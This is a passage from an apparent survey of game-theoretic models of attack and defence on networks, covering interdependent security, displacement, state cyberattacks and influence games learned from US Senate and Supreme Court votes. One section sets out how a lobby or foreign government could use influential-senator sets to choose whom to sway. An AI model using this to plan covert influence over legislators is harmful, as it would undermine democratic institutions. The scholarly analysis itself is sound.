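Adding a direct link from the attacker to port 2 slightly lowers the attacker's payoff, from 0.2428 to 0.2420. (Bloch and colleagues print 0.2456 for the first figure, but their equations give 0.2428. The payoff falls either way.) Both ports intercept a little more, port 2 because it no longer has port 1's checks in front of it and port 1 because attacks on it become more frequent. The attacker would be better off if it could promise never to use the new link, but nobody would have reason to believe the promise. Bloch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

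A single agency running all the checks would also take into account attacks that pass through one port on the way to another. Bloch and colleagues give an example with three targets in a row, worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. When each target defends itself, the first intercepts about 13 percent of attacks, and the attacker's payoff, calculated from their equations, is 0.44. Under joint defence, the first target intercepts half of them and the attacker's payoff drops to 0.25. The defenders' total losses, including the cost of checks, fall from about 0.49 to 0.42, but the first target's own losses rise from 0.12 to 0.21, so the others may have to compensate it for taking part.

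Joint defence does not always lower the attacker's payoff. Bloch and colleagues prove that it does when the targets are in a row and all of them are attacked under both joint and separate defence. With the two ports above, a joint defender would spend less on checks overall, and the attacker's payoff would be 0.247, slightly more than under separate defence.

The game has a single equilibrium if no two targets have the same value, but Bloch and colleagues had no general method for finding out which targets the attacker would consider. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023), in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, solved this for separate defenders:

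1. Remove every node that has no direct link to the attacker and is worth less than all of its neighbours. The attacker never targets such a node, because the one before it on any route is both more valuable and easier to reach. Link the removed node's neighbours to one another so that the routes stay open.
2. Every remaining node now lies on some route along which values rise. It follows that the attacker's targets are exactly the nodes above some cutoff value.
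3. Try each cutoff in turn. For each, draw the routes the attacker would use: straight to a target where possible, and otherwise through the least valuable neighbouring target.
4. Find the attacker's payoff at which the probabilities of attack add up to 1. Only one cutoff gives a payoff consistent with the attacker ignoring everything below it.

The computation needed grows at most with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the network multiplies it by up to 16. The first step would be wrong under joint defence, because a node that nobody attacks may still be a good place to stop attacks on others.

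### People who choose their own links under threat

Social networks rarely have a designer. In *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2015), each person decides which links to buy and whether to pay for immunity. An attacker then looks at the network and infects one person without immunity. The infection spreads along links, stopping at immune people, and destroys everyone infected. Each survivor's payoff is the number of people they can still reach, counting themselves, minus what they spent.

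The nine-person star can arise here without anyone planning it. Suppose that a link and immunity each cost 2 and that the attacker tries to infect as many people as possible. The hub buys immunity, and each leaf buys a link to the hub. The attacker can then infect only one leaf, chosen at random. Each leaf survives with probability 7/8 and then reaches eight people, so its expected payoff is 7 − 2 = 5. Immunity would raise a leaf's expected reach from 7 to 8 but cost 2. The hub's payoff is 8 − 2 = 6, and without its immunity the attacker would infect the whole star. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and the payoffs add up to 46.

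A network with no links is also an equilibrium at these prices. Each person survives with probability 8/9 and reaches only themselves, so the total is 8. If two unprotected people formed a link, the attacker would prefer to target them.

Without an attacker, the equilibria of this game are trees and the empty network. The threat of attack makes people build some backup routes, but Goyal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium among *n* people, with *n* at least 4, has at most 2*n* − 4 links. This limit holds because nobody builds a link that makes no difference after any possible attack, such as a shortcut across a ring that would stay connected without it.

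They also showed that total payoffs stay close to *n*², the value of a fully connected network, with a shortfall that grows no faster than *n* to the power 5/3. This covered attackers who choose at random or try to infect as many people as possible. For attackers who try to do the most damage to total payoffs, they could show it only for connected networks. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, reduced the shortfall to at most a constant times *n*, the same order as with no attacker at all, and covered the most damaging attackers in full. Their result holds under these conditions:

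- The attacker strikes once, the infection always spreads, and immunity never fails.
- The attacker chooses at random, tries to infect as many people as possible, or tries to minimise the summed value of the surviving groups. In the last case, the value of a group must grow at least as fast as the square of its size.
- A link and immunity each cost more than 1, which is the benefit of reaching one more person, and these costs do not rise with the number of people.
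- The equilibrium has at least one link and at least one immune person, which rules out the empty network.

The proof for the most damaging attackers shows that in large networks all such equilibria are connected, and that any attack removes one person and leaves everyone else still connected. If links and immunity both cost 2, "large" means more than 60 people.

Doubez and colleagues also constructed an attacker for whom the result fails. When both costs are 6, there is an equilibrium in which nine people form a connected cluster and everyone else is isolated. With 1,000 people, the total payoff is 1,017 instead of close to a million. This attacker does more harm than one who directly tries to minimise the total, because people anticipate the attacker's behaviour when they choose their links.

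### What carries over to persuasion

The removal models suit attacks that silence people, such as getting accounts suspended or shutting down the outlet that connects two communities. They fit persuasion less well, because a person who believes a false story stays in the network and may repeat it. Persuading the hub of the star may spread the story to all eight followers, whereas removing the hub only cuts them off from one another.

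Links help keep a network connected, but they also help a false story spread, so the two cases need different protection. In the network with two hubs, protecting one hub keeps everyone connected. But if only one hub refuses to pass on a false story, the story can still spread through the other. Keeping a network connected takes one protected member of each separator, whereas keeping a story out of a community takes a whole separator of people who will not repeat it.

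Separators matter in Dziubiński and Goyal's model because a group's value rises faster than its size, whereas votes simply add up. If the nine-person star were worth one point per person, the defender would lose one point when the hub was removed, the same as for a leaf.

The attack-path and immunity models are closer to persuasion, since a story passes through people who can stop it, and a sceptic protects others as an immune person does. But in the attack-path model, an attack does not harm the people it passes through, while a story may convince each of them. In the immunity model, people know that infection would be a disaster and act to avoid it, while someone who believes a false story usually sees no loss and has little reason to seek protection. Infection is also permanent in that model, whereas people can change their minds again, so the models of competing persuaders discussed later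 let opinions move in both directions.

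## Many defenders with interests of their own

A party's national office, local campaigns and consultants exchange files every day, but each usually runs its own computers and pays for its own security. A hacker who gets into one may harm the others too. Each defender considers only its own potential losses, unlike the airport police, who weighed all the losses against the whole cost of protection. The result can be too little protection or too much.

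### Two sites that can harm each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) presents a game between airlines. Each airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags from connecting flights, so its safety also depends on how carefully other airlines screen.

Suppose there are two sites, which could be airlines or party offices. Each can buy protection at a cost *c*. An unprotected site suffers a loss *L* through its own weakness with probability *p*. Protection removes that risk, but not the risk *q* that an unprotected neighbour passes on a loss. A site can suffer the loss only once, as when a hacker publishes all its emails. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 190, a site's expected costs are:

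| | The other site protects | The other site does not |
|---|---|---|
| This site protects | *c* = 190 | *c* + *qL* = 290 |
| This site does not | *pL* = 200 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 280 |

Protection costs a site 190. It removes an expected loss of 200 if the other site also protects, but only 180 if the other does not, because one time in ten the neighbour's failure would have caused the loss anyway. Both sites protecting is therefore an equilibrium, at a cost of 190 each, and so is neither protecting, at an expected cost of 280 each. If neither site protects, a site that starts protecting on its own raises its expected cost to 290.

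At any price between 180 and 200, the sites stay in the bad equilibrium only because each doubts that the other will protect. Between 200 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sites would still be better off if both protected, but each would save money by dropping out, so neither protects.

The number of sites matters if one failure can harm many of them. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, and with more airlines it is less likely to reach any particular one. Protection is worth at least 180 to each airline, however many there are. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If each unprotected machine infects a given neighbour with probability 0.1, the value of protection falls by a tenth for every unprotected neighbour. If no other machine is protected, protecting one is worth about 77 in a network of ten and about 1 in a network of fifty. Kunreuther and Heal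 conclude that in a very large network, nobody will pay for protection unless they expect others to do so. False stories are like viruses in this respect, because one person can pass a story to many others.

The same arithmetic produces tipping points. If protection costs 150, a machine's owner will buy it only if at most two other machines lack it. In a network of ten, seven protected machines are enough to make the other three owners buy protection, but six are not enough to persuade the other four. In *You Only Die Once* (2003), Heal and Kunreuther give conditions for such cascades when the sites differ from one another.

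These results assume that protection does nothing against losses passed on by others. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) lets protection block some of those losses. If it blocks half of them in the two-site example, protection is worth 230 to a site whose neighbour is unprotected and 200 to one whose neighbour is protected, so a site now has more reason to buy protection when its neighbour has none. At a price of 210, exactly one site buys protection and the other relies on it. Vaccination often works like this, because people have less reason to get a vaccine when everyone around them already has it.

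### When the attacker is a player too

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, *p* and *q* are fixed numbers, as if bombs arrived at random. They are hard to estimate because attacks are rare. Chan and colleagues' *interdependent defense game* adds an attacker who chooses where to strike, so the probability of an attack becomes part of the equilibrium.

The attacker chooses which sites to attack. Its payoff is the sites' total expected loss minus the cost of the attacks. With *n* sites there are 2ⁿ combinations of targets, too many to handle in a large network, so Chan and colleagues allow at most one attack at a time. They also assume that a loss can pass from the attacked site to a neighbour but no further. This is reasonable for a bomb in a suitcase but not for a rumour, which can keep spreading.

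Suppose again that there are two sites, protection costs 190 and does not stop transfers, and a loss is worth 1,000. An attack on an unprotected site destroys it with probability 0.5 and passes to the other site with probability 0.3. An attack costs the attacker 80. As in the two-channel game, no combination of fixed choices is stable.

In the mixed equilibrium, both sides are indifferent between their options. Protection saves a site 500 if it is attacked, so the sites are indifferent when the attacker strikes each one with probability 190/500, or 0.38, and stays away with probability 0.24. An attack on an unprotected site does 500 + 300 = 800 of damage, so the attacker is indifferent when each site protects itself with probability 0.9.

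The price of protection determines how often the attacker strikes. If the price rises to 240, the attacker strikes each site with probability 0.48, while the sites protect themselves exactly as often as before. A site that can pass on more damage protects itself more, although it does not care about its neighbours, because it is a more attractive target. If the chance of transfer rises from 0.3 to 0.5, each site protects itself 92 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues call this an implicit form of cooperation.

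The model assumes that the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible and that everyone has reached equilibrium, instead of estimating how often attacks happen. It would need a different attacker payoff to represent an intelligence service that wants one party's emails and not another's.

With many sites, the attack probabilities needed to make every site indifferent usually add up to more than 1, so the attacker must leave some sites alone. If there is at most one attack and protection does not stop transfers, the following method finds every equilibrium in little more than the time it takes to sort a list:

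1. Rank the sites by the attacker's gain from striking them if they are unprotected, after the cost of the attack.
2. Go down the list, giving each site the attack probability that makes it indifferent, until the total reaches 1. The site at which this happens gets whatever probability is left.
3. Let that last site go unprotected. The sites above it protect themselves just often enough to be no more attractive than it is, and the sites below it face no attack and buy no protection.

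There is only one equilibrium unless several sites tie at the cutoff. This method fails if protection stops some transfers. *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (2017), a longer version of the paper, shows that in that case even deciding whether a given attack strategy can be part of an equilibrium is NP-complete. It also gives an efficient way to approximate an equilibrium when the links form a tree that spreads out from a single source.

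For other networks, Chan and colleagues used a method in which each player repeatedly shifts its strategy a little in the direction that improves its payoff. They tested it on a map of the internet from March 2010, with 27,106 nodes and 100,402 links. Each node was a network under one operator, such as an internet provider. Protection blocked at least 95 percent of transfers, and each round of adjustment took one or two seconds.

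In a version with the same costs and losses at every site, the method found exact equilibria in which nobody bought protection. A successful attack cost a site 600 million and protection cost 600,000. An attack on an unprotected site at the edge of the network succeeded nine times in ten, so, leaving transfers aside, protection paid only if the chance of an attack there was above one in 900. The attacker targeted about a thousand sites, mostly at the edge, with roughly equal probability, so the risk to each was just too low to justify buying protection.

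In versions with random costs and losses, the method found only approximate equilibria. As the margin of error shrank, the attacker spread its attacks over more sites, and sites that had nearly always or nearly never protected themselves began to randomise. The experiment shows that a computer can handle a game of this size, but it provides little evidence of how internet providers behave, because the researchers used a real map but chose the costs, losses and transfer probabilities themselves.

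### Protection that sends the attack elsewhere

An attacker who can see the defences will pick the weakest target, so one defender's protection can push the attack onto another. This is called *displacement*, and it gives each defender a reason to buy too much protection instead of too little.

Suppose ten platforms each stand to lose 100 from a successful attack, and full coverage costs each of them 20. The attacker strikes the least protected platform, choosing at random if several tie. If all ten have 50 percent coverage, each faces an expected loss of 5. A platform that raises its coverage to 51 percent pays 0.2 more and eliminates its risk. The others then do the same, and the process ends only when everyone has full coverage. Lou and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium whenever full coverage costs less than the loss it prevents.

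The ten platforms now spend 200 in total to prevent a single loss of 100, so collectively they would do better with no protection at all. The ratio of these two figures, here 2, is the *price of anarchy*, which measures how much worse the defenders do in equilibrium than they could do together. With fifty platforms the ratio is 10, and it grows in proportion to their number.

Lou and colleagues also show that in a more general model, the price of anarchy stays below a fixed limit as the number of defenders grows, provided each defender has some loss even when the attack goes elsewhere. If every platform in the example loses 20 wherever the attack goes, the price of anarchy with fifty platforms is about 1.8 instead of 10. This drop is partly an effect of measuring waste as a ratio, because the extra losses raise both totals equally. Together, the platforms still spend 900 more than they need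 to.

When damage also spreads along links, a defender may not benefit from pushing the attack onto a neighbour. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 nodes divided among one to 64 defenders. When damage rarely spread, more defenders meant more overprotection. When it spread easily, a moderate number of defenders could lead to severe underprotection, because the nodes that most needed protection lay on the borders between different defenders' parts of the network. With one defender per node, protection was often close to the best level, because each defender's incentive to divert attacks roughly offset its neglect of neighbours. So merging a few defenders does not always improve security, though merging all of them would.

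Defenders who guard the same targets but value them differently can also displace attacks by leaving the targets they care less about unprotected. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, give the example of countries that patrol the same waters. In one of their games, a defender gets 7 from a successful attack on a target it cares little about and only 6 from a failed attack on a target it cares about more. It therefore never protects the less important target, since an attack there is the best it can hope for. These games may have no exact equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. However, Gan and colleagues prove that if protection helps every defender, there is always an arrangement in which no defender can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

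### When states attack and firms defend

In a conflict between two countries, the attacker is usually one organisation, whereas many firms may share the defence. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, Lillethun and Sharma (2024) model this as an all-pay auction. At each entry point to a network, attacker and defender both invest without first seeing the other's investments. Whoever invests more wins, but neither gets its money back. An attacker who wins at one entry point can reach every system in the network.

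The two sides use the most resources in such a conflict when they have similar *effective values*, meaning what they stand to gain or lose, adjusted for their costs and the shape of the network. With two entry points, a central defender's effective value is half of what the network is worth to it, because it has to guard both while the attacker needs only one. If two firms each own half the network and guard one entry point, each firm's effective value is half the central defender's, because it ignores the other firm's losses.

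Suppose the network is worth 100 to the attacker and a unit of investment costs each side 1. The table gives the defenders' total expected cost, counting both investments and losses, calculated from Lillethun and Sharma's formulas:

| | Network worth 1,000 to the defenders | Network worth 100 to the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One central defender | 200 | 100 |
| Two separate firms | 300 | 94 |

When the network is worth 1,000, the central defender and the two firms both invest 100. The attacker tries to get in 40 percent of the time against the firms but only 20 percent of the time against the central defender, so a central policy halves expected losses from 200 to 100.

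When the network is worth 100, a central defender invests 25 on average and loses 75. The firms invest about 6 and lose about 88, so they suffer more break-ins but pay less overall. The attacker also invests less, 12.5 on average against the firms and 25 against a central defender. A stronger defence provokes a stronger attack, and in this case the extra security is worth less than it costs. Lillethun and Sharma conclude that governments should impose security standards only where a breach would be very costly and there are few ways in, such as in critical infrastructure.

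Unlike the platforms in the displacement example, these firms never overprotect. The attacker cannot see their investments in advance, so a firm cannot push the attack elsewhere by investing more. The model also assumes that the firms can coordinate when to invest, which probably makes private defence look better than it is.

Private ownership also weakens the star network, which protected its defender well in the previous section. With a central defender, a star is as hard to defend as a network with two entry points, however many systems surround the hub. But an owner of the hub who owns only a tenth of the surrounding systems neglects the hub, and the network becomes roughly as exposed as one with eleven entry points. Lillethun and Sharma give the example of the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system that attackers used to reach many other organisations.

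Lillethun and Sharma also compare attackers who cause damage at once with attackers who stay hidden to gather information. A defender may do better against the more destructive kind, because a major attack is easier to notice and stop. The model does not show which kind any real state prefers, and they do not test it against data on actual attacks.

### What subsidies, mandates and coordination achieve

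A small intervention can have a large effect when careless neighbours are the problem. In the two-site example, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives a minimum fine of just over 10 for an unprotected site, because protection costs 190 but is worth only 180 to a site whose neighbour has none. A subsidy of the same size also works, but the government has to pay it, while a fine that persuades both sites to protect themselves is never collected.

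The government needs to subsidise only one site. If one receives 11, protection costs it 179, which is worth paying whatever the other does. The other site then gains 200 from protection and buys it at the full price. The two sites' combined costs fall from 560 to 369, a saving of 191 for a subsidy of 11. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) finds something similar for two people who each maintain one part of a system that works as long as any part does. Suppose the system has only those two parts, each part fails half the time without repairs, a system breakdown costs each person 1 and a repair costs 0.3. Repairing a part is worth 0.25 to someone who expects no repair from the other, so a subsidy of just over 0.05 to one person guarantees that the system works.

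Kunreuther and Heal also consider arrangements without subsidies:

- **Insurance.** If each site has its own insurer, a site with an unprotected neighbour can expect a discount of only 180 for protecting itself. A single insurer covering both can require both to protect and take 200 off each premium. But if insurers cannot check whether their customers are careful, insurance may destroy the good equilibrium.
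- **Liability.** A site that has to pay for the damage it passes on will buy protection at any price up to 300. Proving where the damage came from is expensive, and after the Lockerbie bombing it took months of forensic work.
- **Mandates.** A rule that everyone must protect is in everyone's interest when each site would protect if it could be sure that the others would. It needs enforcement if protection costs more than 200.
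- **Industry associations.** An airline association can require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags from airlines that do not. A national party could do the same with its campaigns by refusing files from any that lack basic security.

Where displacement is the problem, subsidies and mandates for protection are useless or harmful, because the defenders already buy too much protection. The ten platforms would each have an expected cost of 10 instead of 20 if they agreed not to protect themselves, but each could then escape the attack by breaking the agreement and buying a little protection. A joint defender would remove this temptation. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (2020), Gan, Elkind and colleagues propose pooling the defenders' resources for this reason.

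Defenders gain from coordinating even when they want the same thing. If two teams guard three targets and each chooses one at random, they choose the same target a third of the time. Each target is then guarded with probability 5/9, compared with 2/3 if the teams plan their random choices together so that they never overlap. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (2013), Jiang and colleagues found that the loss from not coordinating can be extremely high in the worst case and was smaller but still significant in simulations.

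Defenders can also share information. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI and cybersecurity, argues that organisations spend too much on their own defences and too little on comparing warning signs, because comparing them would help everyone while private defences partly just move attacks elsewhere. The claim about private spending follows from the paper's model of displacement, but the claim about warning signs rests on an analogy with its results for a single defender. The argument also leaves out reasons a platform may have to keep its data to itself, such as privacy or competition.

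## Votes as equilibria: predicting legislatures and courts

A legislator's or judge's vote may depend on how their colleagues vote. Irfan and Ortiz (2014), in *On influence, stable behavior, and the most influential individuals in networks*, model this as a *linear influence game*. The game extends Granovetter's riot model, in which each person joins once enough others have. It allows some people to have more influence than others, and one person's yes vote can make another more likely to vote no.

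### A committee of four

Each player votes yes (+1) or no (−1). An *influence weight* measures how strongly one player's vote affects another's. It is positive if the second player tends to follow the first, negative if the second tends to do the opposite, and zero if there is no link. Two players can influence each other with different weights. Each player also has a *threshold*, which measures resistance to voting yes.

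To find a player's best response, add up the weights of the colleagues who vote yes, subtract the weights of those who vote no, and compare the result with the threshold. Above the threshold the best response is yes, below it no, and at the threshold either will do. In symbols, player *i* computes

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ,

where *x*ⱼ is the vote of player *j*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the influence of *j* on *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the threshold of *i*. The payoff is *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, which is positive when the vote has the same sign as *f*ᵢ.

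Suppose that A and B belong to one party, C and D belong to another, and all thresholds are zero:

| Influence on | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 2 | – |

If A and B vote yes while C and D vote no, the total influence on A is 2 − 1 = 1, so A prefers to vote yes. The total is 2 for B, 1 − 2 = −1 for C and −1 − 2 = −3 for D, so nobody wants to switch. This is a *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The game has three more: the reverse party split, everyone voting yes, and everyone voting no. In the other twelve combinations, two members of the same party vote differently, and at least one of them would rather switch.

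### Why an equilibrium counts as a stable vote

Irfan and Ortiz treat equilibria as the votes a chamber could settle on, meaning stable outcomes in which no senator would change their vote after seeing everyone else's. They deliberately do not model how the chamber reaches such an outcome. The Senate ended the 2011 debt-ceiling crisis by 74 votes to 26, for example, and they argue that even a full record of the negotiations would be extremely hard to model mathematically.

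Most models of influence in networks describe a process in which a behaviour spreads from a few first adopters, as in Granovetter's model of a riot. These models usually assume that influence is never negative and that nobody drops the behaviour after adopting it. They can end in a state where some of the first adopters would like to drop it.

Suppose D's threshold in the committee is 1.5, and a campaign gets A and C to vote yes while the others start at no. B follows A. The influence on D is 2 − 1 = 1, which is too little, so D stays at no. The spread stops at three yes votes, but C now faces a total of 1 − 2 = −1 and would prefer to vote no, so the three votes last only as long as the campaign can keep C voting yes.

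Irfan and Ortiz learned a game from Senate votes. They fixed a few senators at yes, let the rest respond, and looked for sets of senators that produced the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster (a delaying tactic) with most Democrats in favour. No set of three or fewer succeeded. Of the sets of four, 1,189 did, but in 536 of them at least one of the four would have been better off voting no.

A game may have no pure-strategy equilibrium. If one senator always wants to vote with a colleague, and the colleague always wants to vote against that senator, one of them will always want to switch. Irfan and Ortiz do not let players randomise, so Nash's theorem does not rule this out. In their random games with a mixture of positive and negative weights, up to about 5 percent had no pure-strategy equilibrium.

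### Learning the weights from roll calls

Nobody can observe the weights, so researchers infer them from recorded votes. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) introduced the method that the later studies use. The method needs no information about payoffs, party or who talks to whom.

A good game should make most past votes equilibria, but it should also have few equilibria overall. If all weights and thresholds are zero, every voter is always indifferent and every possible vote is an equilibrium, so the game fits any record and predicts nothing. Honorio and Ortiz favour games with few equilibria by treating each recorded vote as a random draw, with some probability from the equilibria and otherwise from the other outcomes.

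A committee of four voting yes or no has 16 possible outcomes. If a game has 4 equally likely equilibria that together account for 80 percent of past votes, each has a probability of 20 percent. A game with 12 equilibria might account for 90 percent of past votes, but each would have a probability of only 7.5 percent, slightly above the 6.25 percent from guessing among all 16 outcomes. The first game explains the record better, even though it accounts for fewer past votes.

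Counting equilibria is slow, so Honorio and Ortiz prove that games of this type very probably have few of them relative to the number of possible outcomes. This lets them drop the count and concentrate on making past votes into equilibria. The simplest version runs a separate logistic regression for each senator, using the other 99 votes to predict that senator's vote. It chooses the weights and threshold that minimise

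average of log(1 + e^(−*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)) + ρ × (sum of the absolute weights).

The first term is small when the senator's recorded vote was a best response to the others' votes. For example, it is 0.13 if *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ is 2, and 2.13 if it is −2. The second term, called *regularisation*, penalises every unit of influence, so weak links fall to exactly zero. A larger ρ gives a sparser network. If ρ is too small, the regression fits chance patterns in the voting record.

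### Listing every equilibrium

Predicting a vote from the learned weights requires finding the game's equilibria, and Irfan and Ortiz prove that even deciding whether a linear influence game has one is NP-complete. With 100 senators there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of votes, about 10³⁰, too many to check one by one.

The search fixes one senator's vote at a time, starting with the senator who influences the most others. After each step, it calculates the highest and lowest total influence that each senator with a fixed vote could still face. If any of them would switch even in the case most favourable to their fixed vote, the search abandons that branch. In the committee, fixing A at yes and B at no rules out four of the sixteen outcomes, because B follows A regardless of how C and D vote.

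Irfan and Ortiz also save time by removing a small separator to split the network into parts, as in the attack models. They solve each part separately, then combine the solutions and keep the combinations that are equilibria of the whole game. For the Senate of 2007–2009, this cut the running time on a desktop computer from about 15 hours to seven.

### Who is most influential

Irfan and Ortiz define influence relative to a goal, such as everyone voting yes. A set of people is *most influential* for that goal if the desired equilibrium is the only one left once they vote as the goal requires, and no preferable set does the same. Smaller sets are usually preferred, but the definition allows other preferences, such as one based on a cost for each person.

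In the committee, one yes vote cannot guarantee unanimity. If A votes yes, B does too, but C and D may still vote no. Yes votes from any one member of each party are enough. For example, B and D together guarantee unanimity, even though B directly influences only A, and D only C. A member can therefore be influential in this sense without having many links or strong ones.

In every equilibrium other than the goal, at least one member of the set must vote differently than in the goal. Finding the smallest such set is the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard, so Irfan and Ortiz use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the person whose vote eliminates the most remaining equilibria. With *h* equilibria, the result is at most 1 + log *h* times as large as the smallest set. For the 310,608 equilibria of the 2007–2009 Senate, that limit is nearly 14 times as large, but the method usually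 does much better. In one family of random games, it was within one person of the optimum 87 percent of the time and within two 99 percent of the time.

### The Supreme Court, 1994–2004

Irfan and Ortiz learned a game from 971 votes by the nine justices who sat together on the US Supreme Court from 1994 to 2004. In this game, the strongest positive influence was from Antonin Scalia to Clarence Thomas, and influences were negative only between justices from different groups (conservative, liberal and the moderate Anthony Kennedy).

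Of the 971 votes, 589 are equilibria of the learned game, or 61 percent. Two patterns account for 523 of these equilibria. The justices were unanimous in 438 votes, and the five most conservative justices outvoted the other four in 85. Only 66 of the other 448 votes are equilibria, about 15 percent. Irfan and Ortiz learned the game's weights from the same 971 votes, so the 61 percent doesn't show how well the game would predict new votes.

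If Scalia or Thomas votes with the majority along with any one of the four liberals (Stephen Breyer, David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and John Paul Stevens), the only equilibrium is a unanimous decision. If any one of the liberals dissents, the only equilibrium is the conservative 5–4 outcome, so in equilibrium Stevens, for example, never dissents without the other three. These results also imply that the learned game has at most ten equilibria out of 512 possible outcomes. Two are the unanimous and 5–4 outcomes, and in any others the four liberals are in the majority while Scalia and Thomas dissent.

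The way the votes are coded limits how this result can be used. Irfan and Ortiz count a justice as voting yes when they join the majority and no when they dissent. Unanimous rulings for and against the government are therefore coded the same way, so the influential pair can bring about agreement but not a particular ruling.

### The Senate

The game learned for the 101st Congress (1989–1991) has 936 links and 143,601 equilibria, and the one for the 110th (2007–2009) has 762 links and 310,608 equilibria. These sets of equilibria are tiny compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ possible votes, but a forecaster who knows them still cannot say which equilibrium will happen.

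The smallest set that forces a unanimous yes in the 101st Congress has five members: the Democrats Rockefeller and Sarbanes and the Republicans Thurmond, Symms and Dole. None of them is among the senators with the most links. For the 110th Congress, the greedy method found a set of six: the Democrats Kerry, Rockefeller and Lautenberg and the Republicans Bennett, Sessions and Enzi. In each of the other 310,607 equilibria, at least one of these six votes no.

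For the 112th Congress, using votes from May 2011 to August 2012, the set has ten members. Irfan and Ortiz note that this fits the general view that the Senate had become more polarised, because it took a broader group to bring everyone to a consensus. That reading is plausible, but the size of the set also depends on how the researchers build the game, as the later studies show.

They also looked at filibusters in the 110th Congress. Only 15,595 of the equilibria, about 5 percent, have the 60 yes votes needed to end a filibuster. Yes votes from three senators, such as the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republicans Larry Craig and Elizabeth Dole, are enough to guarantee 60 with most Democrats in favour. If the Republicans McCain, McConnell, Coburn and Hutchison all vote no, 9,681 equilibria remain, and none of them reaches 60.

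### What an outside party could do with the list

Irfan and Ortiz write about coalitions of senators and about policies such as reducing smoking. It is a small step to infer that a lobby or a foreign government could use the same calculation to choose its targets. To get the outcome it wanted, it would try to secure the votes of the most influential set of senators and rely on their influence to bring in the others. In the 110th Congress that would mean approaching six senators for unanimity, or three to end a filibuster.

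A lobby can need fewer committed votes to block a bill than to pass it. In the committee of four, it needs two yes votes to guarantee that a bill passes unanimously. If the bill needs three votes, one no from any member is enough to stop it, because the other member of the same party will also vote no. The lobby might not even need a firm commitment. If it raises D's threshold from 0 to 1.5, perhaps by paying for advertisements in D's state, unanimous passage is no longer an equilibrium, although D will still vote yes when C does and A does not.

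An attacker would also care how hard each senator is to sway. A senator who is up for re-election may be easier to sway than one who is retiring, and the definition allows for this by letting the analyst choose a set that is easier to sway over a smaller one. There is often a choice, since several sets of senators in the 110th Congress force the same outcome.

A party whip who knew the list could protect the people on it, for instance by briefing them first or arranging concessions. The lobby might then target other legislators, making this a security game like those in the earlier sections. None of the voting models includes the whip or the lobby as a player, so they give no equilibrium for that contest.

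The calculation also assumes that the learned weights describe real influence, that the targeted senators keep their promises, and that the others settle on the remaining equilibrium. If the first assumption is wrong, the lobby gets only the six votes it bought. An attacker might prefer to interfere with the vote count, which the next section covers.

### Bills that change the game

In the basic game, senators respond to one another in the same way whether the bill concerns a pipeline or a defence budget. Irfan and Gordon (2018), in *The Power of Context in Networks*, add a standard tool from political science, the *ideal point*, which places each senator on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). Each bill has a *polarity* on a similar scale. The product of the two goes into the senator's calculation:

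*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ + (ideal point × polarity) − *b*ᵢ.

In the model, the average Republican in the 114th Senate (2015–2017) has an ideal point of 2.47, and the average Democrat −1.49. The bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline has a polarity of 1.426. Multiplying polarity by ideal point adds about 3.5 to the average Republican's total and takes about 2.1 from the average Democrat's, so colleagues need much more influence to change either vote. On a bill with a polarity near zero, this product is close to zero and the senators mostly respond to one another.

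Irfan and Gordon learned the weights and ideal points from 308 votes in the first session and tested them on 145 votes in the second. A new bill has no learned polarity, so they used the polarity of the earlier bill with the most similar subject codes. For the Keystone vote, which was held out of the training data, the richer game has one equilibrium, which correctly predicts 91 votes. The basic game has 287,400 equilibria for the same vote, with a median of 50 correct predictions, no better than chance. For a climate amendment by Bernie Sanders, the richer game again has one equilibrium, which correctly predicts 92 votes. For a nearly unanimous procedural vote with a polarity close to zero, it has 3,242 equilibria.

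When a bill has only one equilibrium, no influential set of senators can bring about a different stable outcome. If the model is right, lobbying through the network can work only on bills that do not divide the Senate along ideological lines.

The influence weights may also change with the subject of the bill. *Spheres of legislation* (Phillips, Irfan and Ostertag-Hill, 2021) sorted 722 bills from the 114th and 115th Congresses into four overlapping groups and learned a separate basic game for each. In the game for security and the armed forces, 52 of the 89 strongest links between the parties were positive, compared with only 4 of 12 for economics and finance. Four Republicans and four Democrats can force the outcome with the most yes votes in the security game, while energy and infrastructure takes five Republicans and six Democrats.

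They compared these sets with standard measures of centrality, such as a senator's number of links or how often a senator lies on the shortest path between two others. Republicans filled most of the top ten places on most of these measures, whereas the influential sets were almost evenly split between the parties. The sets are split because, as in the committee, each party's members mostly follow one another, so a set drawn from one party leaves the other free to vote no.

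The size of the influential set varies a great deal from one game to another:

| Game | Equilibria | Influential set |
|---|---|---|
| 101st Senate, basic | 143,601 | 5 |
| 110th Senate, basic | 310,608 | 6 |
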